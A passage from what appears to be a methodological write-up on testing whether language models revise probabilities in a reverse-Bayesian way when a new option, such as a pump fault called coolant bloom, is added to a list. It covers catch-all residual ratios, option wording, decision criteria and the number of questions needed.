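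To keep C from being a clue, the tester can state in the prompt, as in the fever example, that a computer picked the added entry at random, here from a catalogue of pump faults and harmless changes. The added entry can still be informative in another way. In Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), people who discover something also learn about their own unawareness. A model that is shown one unfamiliar fault could reasonably infer that there are others and raise the probability of "something else".

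### What the catch-all can reveal

Suppose the model gives a worn seal a probability of 0.50, a blocked intake 0.25 and "something else" 0.25. The experimenter then adds coolant bloom as an option, and the model gives it 0.20. The other probabilities depend on whether the model had already allowed for coolant bloom.

| | A: worn seal | B: blocked intake | C: coolant bloom | Something else | Odds of A to B | C and something else together |
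|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 0.25 |
| C was not considered | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2 to 1 | 0.40 |
| C was part of "something else" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 to 1 | 0.25 |

In the second row, C is a new possibility and takes a fifth of the probability of every existing option, including the catch-all. In the third, the model had already considered C but was uncertain about it, so C's probability comes only from the catch-all. The odds of A to B are 2 to 1 in both rows, so they cannot distinguish unawareness from ordinary uncertainty. The difference shows in the catch-all, which falls to 0.20 in the second row and to 0.05 in the third.

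The check that Becker and colleagues applied to the residual turns this into a single number:

(new probability of C + new probability of "something else") / old probability of "something else"

The test uses the combined probability of C and the catch-all after C is added, divided by the catch-all's probability before. In the example, this ratio is 0.25/0.25 = 1 if the model had fully allowed for C, and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 if it had not considered C. More generally, if the catch-all had probability *r* and C gets probability *w*, the ratio is 1 − w + w/r for an unconsidered C that takes its share proportionally from all the earlier options, including the catch-all. A ratio between 1 and 1.6 in the example would suggest that the model had only partly allowed for C.

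The number is useful only if *r* is fairly large. If the catch-all had just 0.10, it could not supply all of C's 0.20, so A and B would have to lose probability even if the model had already considered C. An experimenter should therefore choose questions where the catch-all gets at least about 0.20. The baseline should come from new runs, separate from those used to choose the questions. Some questions will have been chosen only because their catch-all happened to get a high probability in those runs, and it would then seem to shrink in the next run whichever option was added.

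The 0.20 for the catch-all in the second row is also an assumption. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the odds between A and B, but as Becker and colleagues explain, Karni and Vierø's later theory lets the probability of the catch-all rise or fall after a discovery. If the model treated the discovery as evidence of many more strange pump faults, "something else" might rise to 0.30. A and B would then get 0.33 and 0.17, and the number would be 2. If the model instead treated coolant bloom as almost the only fault missing from its list, "something else" might fall to 0.05, which would reproduce the third row exactly. The result therefore has to agree with the free answers. It would be puzzling if C never came up in 300 free answers but took all its probability from the catch-all.

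Unpacking can produce a false sign of unawareness. If naming an option raises the probability the model gives it, the score will exceed 1 even for a fault the model already had information about. A score of 1.6 from the copy with no prior information about coolant bloom would be weak evidence of unawareness if the copy with that information scored 1.5.

### Why the catch-all is hard to trust

"Something else" is an option too, so it may change the odds between A and B. If it is on every list and its effect is constant, the effect cancels out. But "something else" no longer covers C once C is listed separately, so its effect may change. Comparing the odds from a list of only A and B with those from a list of A, B and "something else" would at least show how large the effect is before C is added.

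The wording matters as well. "None of the above" covers every cause not on the list. "Another mechanical fault" leaves out a power cut, and "unknown" could mean that nobody found the cause. Wording that still covers C after C is listed separately would be worse, because models do not divide probability sensibly between two right answers. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct choice. The average gap between the most and least probable copy ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Liquid d1 picked the first copy in at least 76% of cases.

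"None of the causes listed here" is probably the safest wording, but the experimenter should try at least two others and check that they lead to the same conclusion. Some questions don't allow a catch-all option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), a study of people and language models, includes a prompt for checking whether "none of the above" can replace an answer to a given question.

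Leaving out the catch-all creates other problems. In Munot's study, Jev and Liquid d1 gave an answer for every list that had no correct choice, with an average confidence of 0.49 to 0.87. An experimenter could ask for the probabilities of A and B separately, as in the first urn experiment, and subtract their sum from 1 to get the residual. But Jev's probabilities from separate yes/no questions tended to add up to more than 1, which would make the residual negative.

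How an experimenter asks the question may also determine whether people leave a residual probability for options they haven't seen. Almost all the students in the first urn experiment left none. In the second, students had to fill in a box for unseen colours, and many gave it some probability. The two tasks differed in other ways, but including a box for "something else" may encourage people to assign it some probability. The same could be true of language models.

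### Which results would count

The experimenter should decide in advance how small a shift must be to count as none. Rajput and colleagues used 0.10 nats in two of their rules. For one prediction in the clone test, the 90% interval for the average shift had to lie within 0.10 of zero, and for the yes/no questions the RMS shift had to be below 0.10. The table applies the same margin to both measures, after subtracting the filler's effect.

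| Odds of A to B when C is new | Odds of A to B when C is known | Other evidence | Is the model reverse Bayesian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | A and B lose probability to the new C, and the model never names C unprompted | Supported |
| Shift | Hold | The added entry gives no clue about A or B | Refuted for these questions |
| Shift | Shift by a similar amount | – | Undecided, because any plausible new entry on the list has this effect |
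| Hold | Hold | C's share comes entirely from "something else" | Undecided, because the model may already have allowed for C |
| Interval too wide to show either | – | – | Undecided |

In the third row, the model's probabilities break the ratio rule for familiar options as well as new ones, so the discovery may not be the cause.

A model could also get the first verdict just by scoring each option separately, because its odds would then hold whatever it knows about C. Using a new conversation keeps the model from rescaling the numbers it stated before, but it also removes the earlier beliefs the model is supposed to revise. The experimenter could also run a version in which the model, within one conversation, discusses the breakdown without giving numbers, learns of coolant bloom and only then states its probabilities. Separate conversations without the discovery would provide the baseline.

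The test should include a few questions where the odds ought to change, such as Mahtani's coin, where Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's. Another could present a change of regime by telling the model that the factory may have replaced the pump with a completely different design. The model's old odds of a worn seal to a blocked intake would then no longer be a good guide, and if it acted like the participants in Becker and colleagues' study, it would eventually abandon them. In the main test, the prompt should state that the pump is the same one and that both original faults are still possible.

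The number of questions needed depends on how noisy the answers are. Potash's results for rewording give a rough estimate of that noise, with standard deviations of 0.16 nats for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.5. The key result compares four measurements (C and the filler in each of the two copies), so its standard deviation is twice as large if their errors are independent. A 90% interval of plus or minus 0.05 nats would then take about 110 questions with the lower noise and 500 with the higher.
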